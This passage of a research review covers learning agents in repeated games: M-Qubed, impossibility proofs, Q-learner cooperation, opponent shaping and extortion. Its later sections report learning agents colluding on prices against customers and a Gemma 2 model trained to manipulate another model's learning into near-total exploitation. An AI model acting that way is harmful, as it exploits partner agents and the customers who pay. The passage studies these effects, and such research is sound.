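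M-Qubed is optimistic because it starts every Q-value at the highest possible long-run payoff. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so that maximum is 1/(1 − δ) = 20. Actions it has rarely tried then look better than those it has tried more often, so it keeps exploring while the estimates slowly fall. In Crandall and Goodrich's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 0.6 per round and mutual defection 0.2, which are worth 12 and 4 over the long run. The falling estimates reach 12 first, so two such learners can settle on cooperation before defection starts to look acceptable. The haggling agents lower their demands in much the same way.

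Crandall and Goodrich prove that M-Qubed's average payoff is at least its security level in the long run, whatever the other players do. They tested this in rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that could see M-Qubed's strategy. M-Qubed earned close to nothing at first, but by about round 3,500 it was getting the 0.5 per round that random play guarantees.

M-Qubed's guarantee is useful only over many rounds. In games with two actions, it tolerates a total loss of between 200 and 400 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner cheats loses only 0.2 points per round compared with its security level, so the partner could cheat at least 1,000 times before M-Qubed reached its limit. Over the 300,000 rounds of Crandall and Goodrich's experiments, the tolerated loss averages about a thousandth of a point per round. In a twelve-order contract, M-Qubed would never get near its limit,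 so the guarantee would be worthless.

In self-play, M-Qubed did well in nine of ten test games. Its payoffs came close to the Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their security levels. In the prisoner's dilemma, that solution is mutual cooperation. In the tenth game, the players have to take turns, and M-Qubed learned to do this only with a longer memory. When Crandall and Goodrich removed the optimism, M-Qubed did worse than any other variant they tried, but removing the maximin strategy made no clear difference in self-play.

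M-Qubed also played in tournaments against 16 other learning algorithms. It had the highest average payoff over twelve games, 0.616 per round, compared with 0.600 for the runner-up. It also came first in the prisoner's dilemma, but with only 0.301 per round, which suggests that most pairs mostly defected.

In a second, evolutionary tournament, successful algorithms took over a growing share of a population. A simple learner called S-alg, which has no security guarantee, ended up with 98.6% of the population in the prisoner's dilemma, and M-Qubed had the remaining 1.4%. S-alg presumably benefited as the less cooperative algorithms died out, because cooperating then carried little risk. Over all twelve games, M-Qubed had the largest average share, at 34.2%.

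M-Qubed did worst in games where a player gains by insisting on its favourite outcome. In Battle of the Sexes, where each player prefers a different way of coordinating, it came tenth out of 17. An agent willing to compromise tends to give in to one that is not, and the loss limit never takes effect because even the worse way of coordinating is above the agent's security level.

### The partner that no learner can handle

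The evidence that M-Qubed cooperates is experimental. One obstacle to proving that a learner will cooperate with any willing partner is that testing the partner's strategy can permanently end cooperation. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) gives an example from earlier work. The best reply to a partner that always cooperates is to defect forever, while the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate. An agent can tell the two apart only by defecting, after which grim trigger never cooperates again.

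Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, therefore consider only partners that forgive. They call a partner open-ended if the long-run average payoff an agent gets from settling on any given option doesn't depend on what happened before, so the agent can always recover from its mistakes. They prove that even then, for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner with which it does worse than some fixed action would have done.

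The proof uses a coordination game. Alice and Bob each pick one of N options in every round, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 if not. Alice is the learner, and Bob knows her algorithm.

Suppose first that Alice always settles on one option in the end. Bob can calculate how long this is likely to take if he picks at random, and which option she is least likely to settle on. He picks at random for that long. After that, he plays the unlikely option whenever she has just used it, and otherwise keeps picking at random. By then she has most likely settled on a different option, so she matches him in only one round out of N. She could have had a payoff of 1 per round with the option she dropped.

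Now suppose Alice never stops exploring. Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current option. He picks at random until just after that point, then starts matching her if she is still there, but she has nearly always moved on. With ten options, she averages about 0.1, which is her security level, although sticking with any one of them would have brought her close to 1.

A learner could also randomize whether it ever settles. Bob then uses whichever of the two strategies hurts Alice more. Loftin and Oliehoek show that her average shortfall is at least roughly ½ × ((N − 2)/N)², where N is the number of options. This bound is about 0.06 with three options and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

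This Bob is contrived to defeat one particular algorithm. Against some learners his strategy may be impossible to compute, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could cope with every computable open-ended partner. But an ordinary learner can cause a milder form of the same problem. Fictitious play, for instance, chooses the best reply to the partner's average behaviour so far. If the buyer's agent has used one option for 1,000 rounds, it may have to use another for 1,000 rounds before a supplier's agent using fictitious play follows. A buyer that tests each option for only 100 rounds would learn nothing useful.

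### What a learner has to assume

A learner can avoid the impossibility result if its partner reacts within a fixed time. Loftin and Oliehoek point to existing algorithms that do as well as the best of a set of strategies if the partner's long-run behaviour becomes clear within a fixed number of rounds, however long the history. They would rather assume that the partner adapts for sensible reasons, for example that it uses a complicated strategy only if it expects to gain more than from a simple one. They suggest two ways to make this precise but leave the algorithms to later work.

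Other researchers limit the partner's memory. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a new measure of regret in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. The usual measure is flawed because it compares an agent's payoff with what a fixed action would have earned if the partner had made the same moves. By that measure, two tit-for-tat players accumulate regret in every round they cooperate, since each gets 2 and could have had 3 by defecting. The new measure accounts for how the partner would have retaliated, so tit-for-tat has low regret when it plays itself.

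They prove that no learner can keep this regret low against partners with perfect memory, and that how fast the comparison strategy may change also matters. Their algorithms therefore assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially. In their experiments, learners that minimised the new kind of regret reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma is harder. One algorithm's two-player guarantee requires that even the latest move change the probability of any action by at most about an eighth, and retaliation that weak would not deter a defector at the payoffs used here.

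A learner could also study its future partners in advance. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers a population of agents that learn competently and also do well with each other. A newcomer may still fail to cooperate with them, because they may rely on an arbitrary convention, such as a secret handshake in their opening moves. But if it has records of how they play together, it can imitate them until play settles into an efficient pattern, and then commit to a strategy that gives its partner no reason to leave that pattern except for something better. This takes far less data than imitating them throughout. However, the standard of success is an efficient equilibrium of a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

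In *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) present a learner that does achieve efficient play in games of this kind, including turn-taking where that gives both players higher payoffs than steady cooperation. The learner doesn't know the payoffs at the start, and its total shortfall over T rounds grows only slightly faster than T to the power 2/3. It aims for a fair bargain with a copy of itself and for its security level against anyone else, but someone has to tell it which of the two it is facing.

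DiGiovanni and Tewari's own algorithm, LAFF, learns this during play, and it also addresses the bullying that hurt M-Qubed. It has several sub-algorithms, each suited to a certain kind of opponent. LAFF starts with the one that would earn the most against the right kind of opponent, and moves on to the next if its payoffs are too low. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy that enforces a fair bargain by holding the other player to its security level for several rounds after a deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, two rounds of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable, because a defector gains 1 by cheating and loses 1 in each round of punishment.

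LAFF provably has low regret against three kinds of opponent: those with fixed strategies and short memories, those that learn to follow its lead, and arbitrary adversaries, against which the target is only LAFF's security level. An opponent that tries to exploit LAFF also provably loses out in proportion to the length of the game, so developers have no incentive to build one. Unlike M-Qubed, LAFF needs the other player's payoffs as input.

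## Q-learning agents and the weight of the future

M-Qubed and LAFF add safeguards to a learning rule. Plain Q-learning, the rule inside M-Qubed, has no safeguards to protect a security level or enforce a fair bargain. Economists use it widely to study how learning algorithms behave. Their experiments examine whether learners actually cooperate when a higher discount factor makes cooperation possible, which the folk theorem leaves open.

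### How a Q-learner decides

A Q-learner keeps a table of Q-values like M-Qubed's, with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. If it remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma, there are four situations: both players cooperated, both defected, only the learner defected, or only its partner did. After each round, the learner updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

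The learning rate α determines how much one round can change an estimate. Suppose the buyer's agent has α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and values both actions after mutual cooperation at 20, which is what cooperating forever would bring. It defects and gets 3. The supplier's agent usually retaliates, so the buyer's agent values its best action in the new situation at only 12. Its estimate for defecting falls to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 12) = 19.38, below the 20 for cooperating. With a low δ, the retaliation would have had little effect on the estimate.

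With a small probability ε, the learner picks its action at random instead of by Q-value. This exploration lets it discover that an action it had rated poorly has become worthwhile.

A Q-learner with no memory treats every round as the same situation, so it has only two Q-values, one for each action. It can't reward or punish its partner, because its next move doesn't depend on what the partner just did, so the partner loses nothing by defecting. Such learners may still cooperate some of the time. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that earlier theoretical work showed memoryless learners can get stuck where both actions look equally good. They consider this partial cooperation an artefact of the missing memory, since no threat of punishment supports it.

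Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as early as 1996. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026) that the study examined how well the learners performed but didn't vary the game's parameters.

### Three rewards and four discount factors

Kasberger and colleagues varied the reward for mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, setting it at 32, 40 or 48. Each player gets 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. If we rescale these payoffs so that the payoff for mutual defection is 1 and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 3, the three rewards become about 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8. The reward of 2 used elsewhere in this report falls between the first two.

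The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of learners for each combination of reward and discount factor. The exploration rate began at 100% and fell toward zero. Training ended once neither learner had changed its preferred action in any situation for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. They then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. For comparison, they ran four of the games with 240 people and took the human results for the other eight mostly from earlier experiments. After each round, the human games continued with probability δ.

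The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative, first for learners with one round of memory and then for people.

| δ | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| **0.75** | 0 / 19 | 0 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| **0.90** | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| **0.95** | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People and Q-learning agents both generally cooperate more when the future matters more, but the learners need a much higher δ before they start cooperating. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in every game except the one with δ = 0.50 and a reward of 32, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium isn't enough to produce cooperation. In an earlier version of the study, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) also calculated how high δ must be for a player to choose grim trigger if it thinks its partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or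 always defect. With a reward of 40, the threshold is 0.61. With the same reward and δ = 0.75, which is above the threshold, people cooperated 60% of the time and the learners 0.35%.

People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. If anything, the comparison favors the Q-learners, because their figures come from after training, while the human figures include the rounds in which people were still learning. People also needed only a few games to learn. A Q-learner could not learn this much over a twelve-order contract, so its developer would have to train it beforehand.

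More exploration widens the gap in cooperation between easy and hard games. In the baseline, a learner would try each entry in its table about 20 times by chance, on average. When the researchers raised this to 1,000, cooperation at δ = 0.95 rose from 55% to 85% with a reward of 40, and from 60% to 91% with a reward of 48. With a reward of 32, it fell from 38% to 8%.

Longer memory didn't reliably increase cooperation. At δ = 0.95 and baseline exploration, learners with three rounds of memory cooperated less than those with one, at all three rewards. With two rounds of memory, heavy exploration and a reward of 48, cooperation rose from about 3% at δ = 0.75 to above 99% at δ = 0.90.

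These results concern learners that update only the value of the action they took. Kasberger and colleagues cite other work in which learners also update the value of the action they didn't take and cooperate less.

### The strategies behind the numbers

With one round of memory, researchers can read a learner's strategy directly from its table. These are the main strategies, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

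| After the last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | D | C | C | C | D |
| **Only the partner defected** | D | D | D | D | D |
| **Only the player defected** | D | D | C | D | D |
| **Both defected** | D | D | D | C | C |

People who cooperated mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The learners almost never used grim trigger when they kept the same partner. They relied largely on win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection and then cooperates again, and on lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. (Kasberger and colleagues call the second strategy win-shift-lose-shift.)

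Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate only half the time. This explains why, oddly, the learners in the first table cooperate less at δ = 0.95 than at 0.90 when the reward is 48. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) estimated that the share of lose-shift players rises from 56% to 64% between those two values. Lose-shift is also easy to exploit. A player that defects when its partner cooperates gets 50 instead of 48, and both then defect in the next round, as they would have anyway.

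Win-stay, lose-shift is sturdier, but its punishment lasts only one round. Cheating is unprofitable only if δ is at least

(gain from one defection) / (loss from one round of mutual defection).

With a reward of 48 this threshold is about 0.09, and with 40 it is 0.67. With a reward of 32, a player who cheats gains 18 and then loses only 7, so no δ is high enough to make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium. Kasberger and colleagues found that 92% of heavily exploring learners always defected in that game at δ = 0.95. They wrote that the learners did so even though win-stay, lose-shift was an equilibrium, but it was not, which makes the learners' behaviour much less puzzling. With the payoffs used elsewhere in this report, the gain and the loss are both 1, so win-stay, lose-shift would need a δ of 1.

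Cooperation was rarer in a variation where ten learners switched partners at random after each game, as people do in laboratory experiments. It stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40. Lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Training also took longer with ten learners, which may account for part of the difference.

### How much margin cooperation needs

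Cooperation that is barely an equilibrium may be too fragile for learners to sustain. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) tested how far conditions must exceed the minimum for equilibrium before learners cooperate. He simulated 100 games for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. The learners remembered one round and never stopped exploring, and their learning and exploration rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.1.

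Schaefer rescales payoffs so that mutual defection yields 0 and defecting on a cooperator yields 1. If r is the reward for mutual cooperation on this scale and δ is the discount factor, grim trigger is an equilibrium when r + δ is at least 1. The margin above this threshold, r + δ − 1, can't exceed 1.

The margin doesn't determine cooperation by itself, because it ignores what a cooperator loses to a defector. Schaefer therefore adds a second measure based on an imagined population in which some players use grim trigger, the rest always defect, and the strategy that earns more spreads. Grim trigger takes over if its share starts above a tipping point, and disappears if it starts below. The measure compares how strongly the population moves towards each end. Schaefer finds that cooperative strategies start to appear among Q-learners when

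(pull towards cooperation) / (pull towards defection) = δ/(1 − δ) × K × ε,

where K is a number fitted to the simulations that rises with the learning rate. When the margin is more than half its maximum, cooperation rises sharply at this boundary. With smaller margins the rise is more gradual, and some slow learners cooperate well before the formula predicts it.

With the payoffs used elsewhere in this report, r is 1/2. The formula then gives a boundary of about δ = 0.64 if the learning and exploration rates are both 0.01, and about 0.95 if both are 0.1. Grim trigger is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5, regardless of these rates, so the settings of the learning algorithm can matter as much as the game. The two boundary estimates are rough because the margin at these payoffs is always below half its maximum, and Schaefer fitted K to games with larger margins.

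Schaefer counts a pair as cooperative if it returns to cooperation after mutual defection and neither player exploits the other more than half the time. This definition includes pairs of lose-shift players but excludes pairs of grim-trigger players, so Schaefer's results aren't directly comparable with the percentages of Kasberger and colleagues. Across 24 versions of the game from laboratory experiments, human and Q-learner cooperation had a correlation above 0.8 once people had played several games.

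### Pessimistic starting values are not a worst-case rule

A Q-learner's table needs starting values. In Schaefer's main simulations, every entry started at the value of cooperating forever. When Schaefer started them at the value of mutual defection instead, cooperation was lower throughout the range tested. The boundary stayed in roughly the same place, but cooperation rose less steeply there.

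The update rule suggests why. At δ = 0.9 and the payoffs used here, an optimistic learner starts with every entry at 20. Mutual defection yields 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so its estimate for defecting falls below its estimate for cooperating, and it tries cooperating. A pessimistic learner starts with every entry at 10. Mutual defection yields 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which matches its estimate, so it has no reason to change. If it explores by cooperating while its partner defects, it gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and its estimate for cooperating falls.

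This resembles the behaviour of a maximin player but has a different cause. Pessimistic starting values are low initial estimates of each action's return, which experience overwrites. The learner still chooses the action with the highest estimate, without considering the worst possible partner. If its partner always plays tit-for-tat, under fairly mild conditions a Q-learner that keeps exploring will find the best reply however pessimistically it began, and for a patient learner that reply is to cooperate. A maximin player that allows for a permanent defector would still never cooperate first.

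Starting values also matter less if the learner explores a lot early on. Kasberger and colleagues started their tables at roughly the value of getting 6 in every round, which is lower than any payoff in their game. They also tried several other starting points, some optimistic, and found broadly the same strategies. Their learners began by moving entirely at random, which probably replaced most of the initial guesses before they had much effect. Schaefer's learners, by contrast, explored in at most 10% of rounds.

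### A proof that learners can leave mutual defection

Bertrand and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, Q-learners that start by always defecting learn to cooperate. The proof covers only self-play in which both players remember one round and use the same Q-table, so they change strategy at the same moment.

The learners end up with win-stay, lose-shift, so δ must be above the threshold for that strategy. If mutual cooperation pays 2.5 instead of 2 and the other payoffs stay at 1, 3 and 0, the threshold is 1/3. At δ = 0.9, mutual defection forever is worth 10, mutual cooperation forever is worth 25, and alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth about 17.1.

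The starting values must make defection look better in every situation, but leave cooperation within reach:

- The value of cooperating after mutual defection must be between 10 and 17.1.
- The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between 17.1 and 25. It must also be higher than the value of defecting after mutual defection.

Suppose the learners value cooperating at 15 after mutual defection and at 20 after mutual cooperation, and value defecting at 16 and 21 in the same situations. Without exploration, they learn to cooperate in three stages:

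1. **Both always defect.** Each round pays only 1, so the value of defecting after mutual defection sinks from 16 towards 10. When it drops below 15, both learners start cooperating after mutual defection.
2. **Both play lose-shift.** They now alternate between cooperation and defection. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 21 towards 17.1. When it drops below 20, both start cooperating after mutual cooperation too.
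3. **Both play win-stay, lose-shift.** They cooperate in every round, and the value of doing so rises from 20 towards 25, so nothing makes them switch back.

If the first value had started below 10, the learners would have defected forever. If the second had started below 17.1, they would have stayed in the second stage. Lose-shift, the strategy Kasberger and colleagues often found, is thus an intermediate stage on the way to full cooperation.

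When the learners explore, the theorem guarantees only that they reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift, with high probability, if the learning rate and exploration rate are both small enough. In simulations with δ = 0.6, smaller rates made cooperation more likely, and learners that explored with probability 0.2 never cooperated. Too many random moves disrupt the pattern of reward and punishment that makes win-stay, lose-shift worthwhile.

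Bertrand and colleagues also tried deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. They first trained the network against a random player. It learned to always defect, but its estimated payoff from defecting was higher than mutual defection would bring. The network then played against itself, with exploration falling from 50% to 1%, and settled on win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 steps.

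The proof's main limitation is that both agents share one table. If the buyer's and seller's agents came from different developers, they would have separate tables and could switch at different times, as the infra-Bayesian hagglers do. Bertrand and colleagues have no proof for separate learners, but they cite simulations in which such learners move between several strategies and play win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

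### When cooperation is collusion

Suppose both learners set prices for suppliers. Each supplier can cooperate by charging a high price or defect by undercutting the other. If the learners discover win-stay, lose-shift, the suppliers earn more because the manufacturer pays higher prices. Economists call this collusion, and antitrust law prohibits sellers from agreeing to do it. Kasberger and colleagues note that Q-learners in simulated markets often learn high prices, cut them after a rival undercuts, and then gradually raise them again. A higher δ can therefore help the two players and harm their customers.

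Some evidence also comes from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. In the more recent *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, Martin, Normann and colleagues simulated pairs of firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, and found more competitive outcomes when the firms were alike than when they were very different. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested whether people playing firms in an experiment would hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm that colludes.

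## Learners that influence each other's learning

The Q-learners in the previous section treat their partner as part of the environment and ignore that it is also learning. An agent that accounts for its partner's learning can choose its moves partly to influence what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the goal is to cooperate with the "opponent".

### Why independent learners end up defecting

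A small model shows what goes wrong without shaping. Suppose the supplier's agent has one adjustable setting, q, the probability that it cooperates in any round. The buyer's agent has two. It cooperates with probability y if the supplier's agent cooperated in the last round and with probability x if it defected, so tit-for-tat is y = 1 and x = 0. Let b = yq + x(1 − q) be how often the buyer's agent cooperates. Cooperating costs a player 1 and brings the other 2, so over a long game the average payoffs are

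supplier: 1 − q + 2b

buyer: 1 − b + 2q.

In the simplest form of gradient learning, each agent repeatedly adjusts its settings in the direction that raises its own payoff, treating the other's settings as fixed. With q fixed, cooperating only loses the buyer's agent points, so it lowers both y and x. The supplier's agent gains −1 + 2(y − x) for each unit by which it raises q, so it benefits from cooperating only if y exceeds x by more than 1/2. If all three settings start at 1/2, the supplier's agent gets nothing in return for cooperating, so it lowers q. With equal learning speeds, q and x fall to zero while y stops at about 0.36, which is too low to make cooperation worthwhile, so both agents end up defecting forever.

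Neither agent has made a mistake by its own standard, because each step improved its results against its partner's behavior at the time. Q-learners can escape this trap, but only with suitable starting values and a high enough δ.

### One step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learner called LOLA that looks one learning step ahead. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' settings, V₁ and V₂ their payoffs, and η the partner's learning rate. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

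V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂).

The added part is the partner's next learning step, which depends on θ₁ because how the agent treats the partner affects what the partner learns.

In the small model, with every setting at 1/2, raising y by a little directly lowers the buyer's agent's score by half that amount. It also makes cooperation more rewarding for the supplier's agent, whose next step in q grows by 2η times the change in y. Each unit of q is worth 2 to the buyer's agent, so the indirect gain is 4η times the change in y. If η is above 1/8, this gain exceeds the direct loss and the buyer's agent raises y. Both effects lead it to lower x, since rewarding a defection loses points and encourages more defection. The buyer's agent therefore moves towards tit-for-tat, and once y − x passes 1/2, the supplier's agent starts to cooperate out of self-interest.

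Foerster and colleagues found similar results with more complex agents, which had separate probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Their payoffs were 3 points lower than those used here, so the averages below are 3 points higher than the ones they reported. With δ = 0.96 and 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.02 points per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94, and 81% of them learned tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, reports that this surprised the researchers, who had repeatedly seen independent learners defect.

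A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner got 1.72, and its partner got 1.46. Each developer would therefore do better to pick LOLA, whichever of the two learners the other picked. A more elaborate version that assumes its partner is a LOLA agent got only 1.83 against LOLA, so Foerster and colleagues saw no sign of an arms race.

But to use the formula, an agent needs its partner's settings, payoffs and learning rule, which no supplier is likely to hand over. An agent can estimate the settings from its partner's moves, but it then cooperates less. In a grid game where players should collect only coins of their own colour, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the settings. LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In *COLA* (2022), Timon Willi and colleagues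 call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

### Extortion

Shaping can also be exploitative. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can tie its partner's payoff to its own on unequal terms, which they called extortion. Suppose the buyer's agent always defects after the supplier's agent defects, and cooperates only four times out of five after the supplier's agent cooperates. When the supplier's agent cooperates, it loses 1 in that round but gains 1.6 on average in the next, so it does best to cooperate in every round. It then averages 1.6 per round, and the buyer's agent averages 2.2. Whatever the supplier's agent does in a long game, the buyer's agent's surplus over the security level of 1 is twice as large as its own.

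Extortion works only if the victim adapts. If a supplier's agent always defects, the extorter gets a payoff of only 1. Two copies of this extorter also do badly together, because each cooperates at most four-fifths as often as the other, so cooperation dies out.

According to Dharna and colleagues, a later shaping method called M-FOS also learned this kind of extortion, without any model of how its opponent learned. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues reported in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) that their agents extorted ordinary learners but cooperated with one another, although the agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Their explanation is that agents learn to extort by playing against easy victims, and that when two extorters meet while both are still learning, each pushes the other to cooperate more, so they end up cooperating.

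### From varied partners to cooperation

In that earlier work, some agents learned quickly and others learned slowly by watching them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, removed this division. Its agents are small sequence models that choose each move based on everything that has happened in the game so far. These models can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights slowly, between games. The same agent can therefore be both a fast learner that others shape within a game and a slow learner that shapes others across many games.

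Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs equal to those used here minus 1. The length was fixed, but Weis and colleagues judged 100 rounds long enough for small networks to treat the game as endless. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent. In the other half, it played against a fixed strategy with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told what kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the moves.

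The researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard algorithm, and with a method they call predictive policy improvement. The second method trains a model to predict the whole course of a game, then uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to higher payoffs. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds.

The random strategies can't have taught them this directly. Over a long game, steady cooperation earns more than steady defection against only about 7% of such strategies, because few of them reward cooperation strongly enough. Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation to a chain of effects instead, and they tested its links one at a time:

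1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. When they tested it against particular strategies, it recognised each one within the game and moved to the best reply.
2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to cooperate just enough to keep the frozen one cooperating, and took the larger share of the payoffs.
3. **Mutual extortion.** They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within each game, each drew the other towards more cooperation. Training then built this into the weights, and cooperation rose further from game to game.

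The second link makes the third possible. An agent that adapts to its partner is vulnerable to extortion, which gives the partner a reason to do something other than defect.

Two further experiments removed the need to adapt. In one, the agents met only other learning agents. In the other, the random strategies stayed in the pool, but each agent received its partner's exact probabilities at the start, or a marker if the partner was a learner. Both ended in mutual defection. The second result is more informative because the agents still met the same variety of partners. They could presumably use the information they received to learn a suitable reply to each partner, so they did not need to adapt during a game, and other learners had no such adaptation to influence.

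The third link is weaker for A2C than for the new method. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. A2C extorters also took more from their frozen victims, about 2.25 points per round on the scale used here, compared with 1.9 for the new method. Weis and colleagues can't tell whether A2C produced better extorters or easier victims.

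### When different shapers meet

Mutual extortion led to cooperation between agents from the same laboratory, trained in the same way. But the buyer's and supplier's agents might come from different developers who chose different methods. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament closer to this case.

In their own entrant, DUOS, a neural network rather than a hand-written learning rule determines how the agent's probabilities of cooperating change after every match. The researchers trained this network to maximise the agent's total payoff over a long series of matches. Its only inputs are the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. The partner was a copy of the agent in 40% of the training, an ordinary learner in another 40%, and a nearly constant cooperator or defector in the rest. Later rounds added opponents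 built to exploit the agent.

DUOS starts out cooperating about half the time against an ordinary learner. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. To check that this was shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the series with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match. The learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The way DUOS changed over time had led the learner to cooperate, since the final strategy alone gives a partner little reason to do so. Paired with a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

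The table gives average payoffs per round for some of the pairings. In this game, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. SHAPER is a successor to M-FOS, and both trained only against ordinary learners.

| First agent | Second agent | First gets | Second gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Ordinary learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
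| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| DUOS | DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| DUOS | LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
| DUOS | M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| LOLA | SHAPER | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| M-FOS | SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |

Two agents that both know how to extort don't reliably cooperate. M-FOS and SHAPER did little better than two players who always defect. An agent's training partners seem to matter a great deal. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS partly against other M-FOS learners, pairs of them scored 2.99 each. This fits the argument that agents need to learn from both victims and equals, but also suggests the cooperation may not extend to unfamiliar partners. DUOS finished first in this game with an average of only 2.18, although it scored less than its partner in six of its eight pairings.

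Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier results before using them. They succeeded with LOLA, which scored 1.96 on the scale used here, compared with 1.02 for ordinary learners. Their reconstruction of the method by Meulemans and colleagues learned to shape ordinary learners, but they could not reproduce the training in a mixed group, which Weis and colleagues build on. No code for the method is public, so the reconstruction may be at fault.

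### Shaping language models

Language models can shape each other's learning too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of Gemma 2 models with two billion parameters each. Each pair played five 20-round games in a row. One model, an ordinary learner, was given only the last round's moves and updated its weights after every game. The other, the shaper, was given a running count of all past outcomes and updated its weights only after the fifth game, so its training rewarded moves that raised its score in later games by influencing the other model's updates.

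They first ran each game with two ordinary learners for comparison. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, altered** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

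In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper began by cooperating a lot, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew nearly all its cooperation. This goes beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, which leaves the victim a reason to cooperate. The partner went on cooperating with an agent that almost always defected, even though defecting would have given it a payoff of at least 1. It may no longer have tried defection often enough to learn this. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes did not have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come from the extra information alone.

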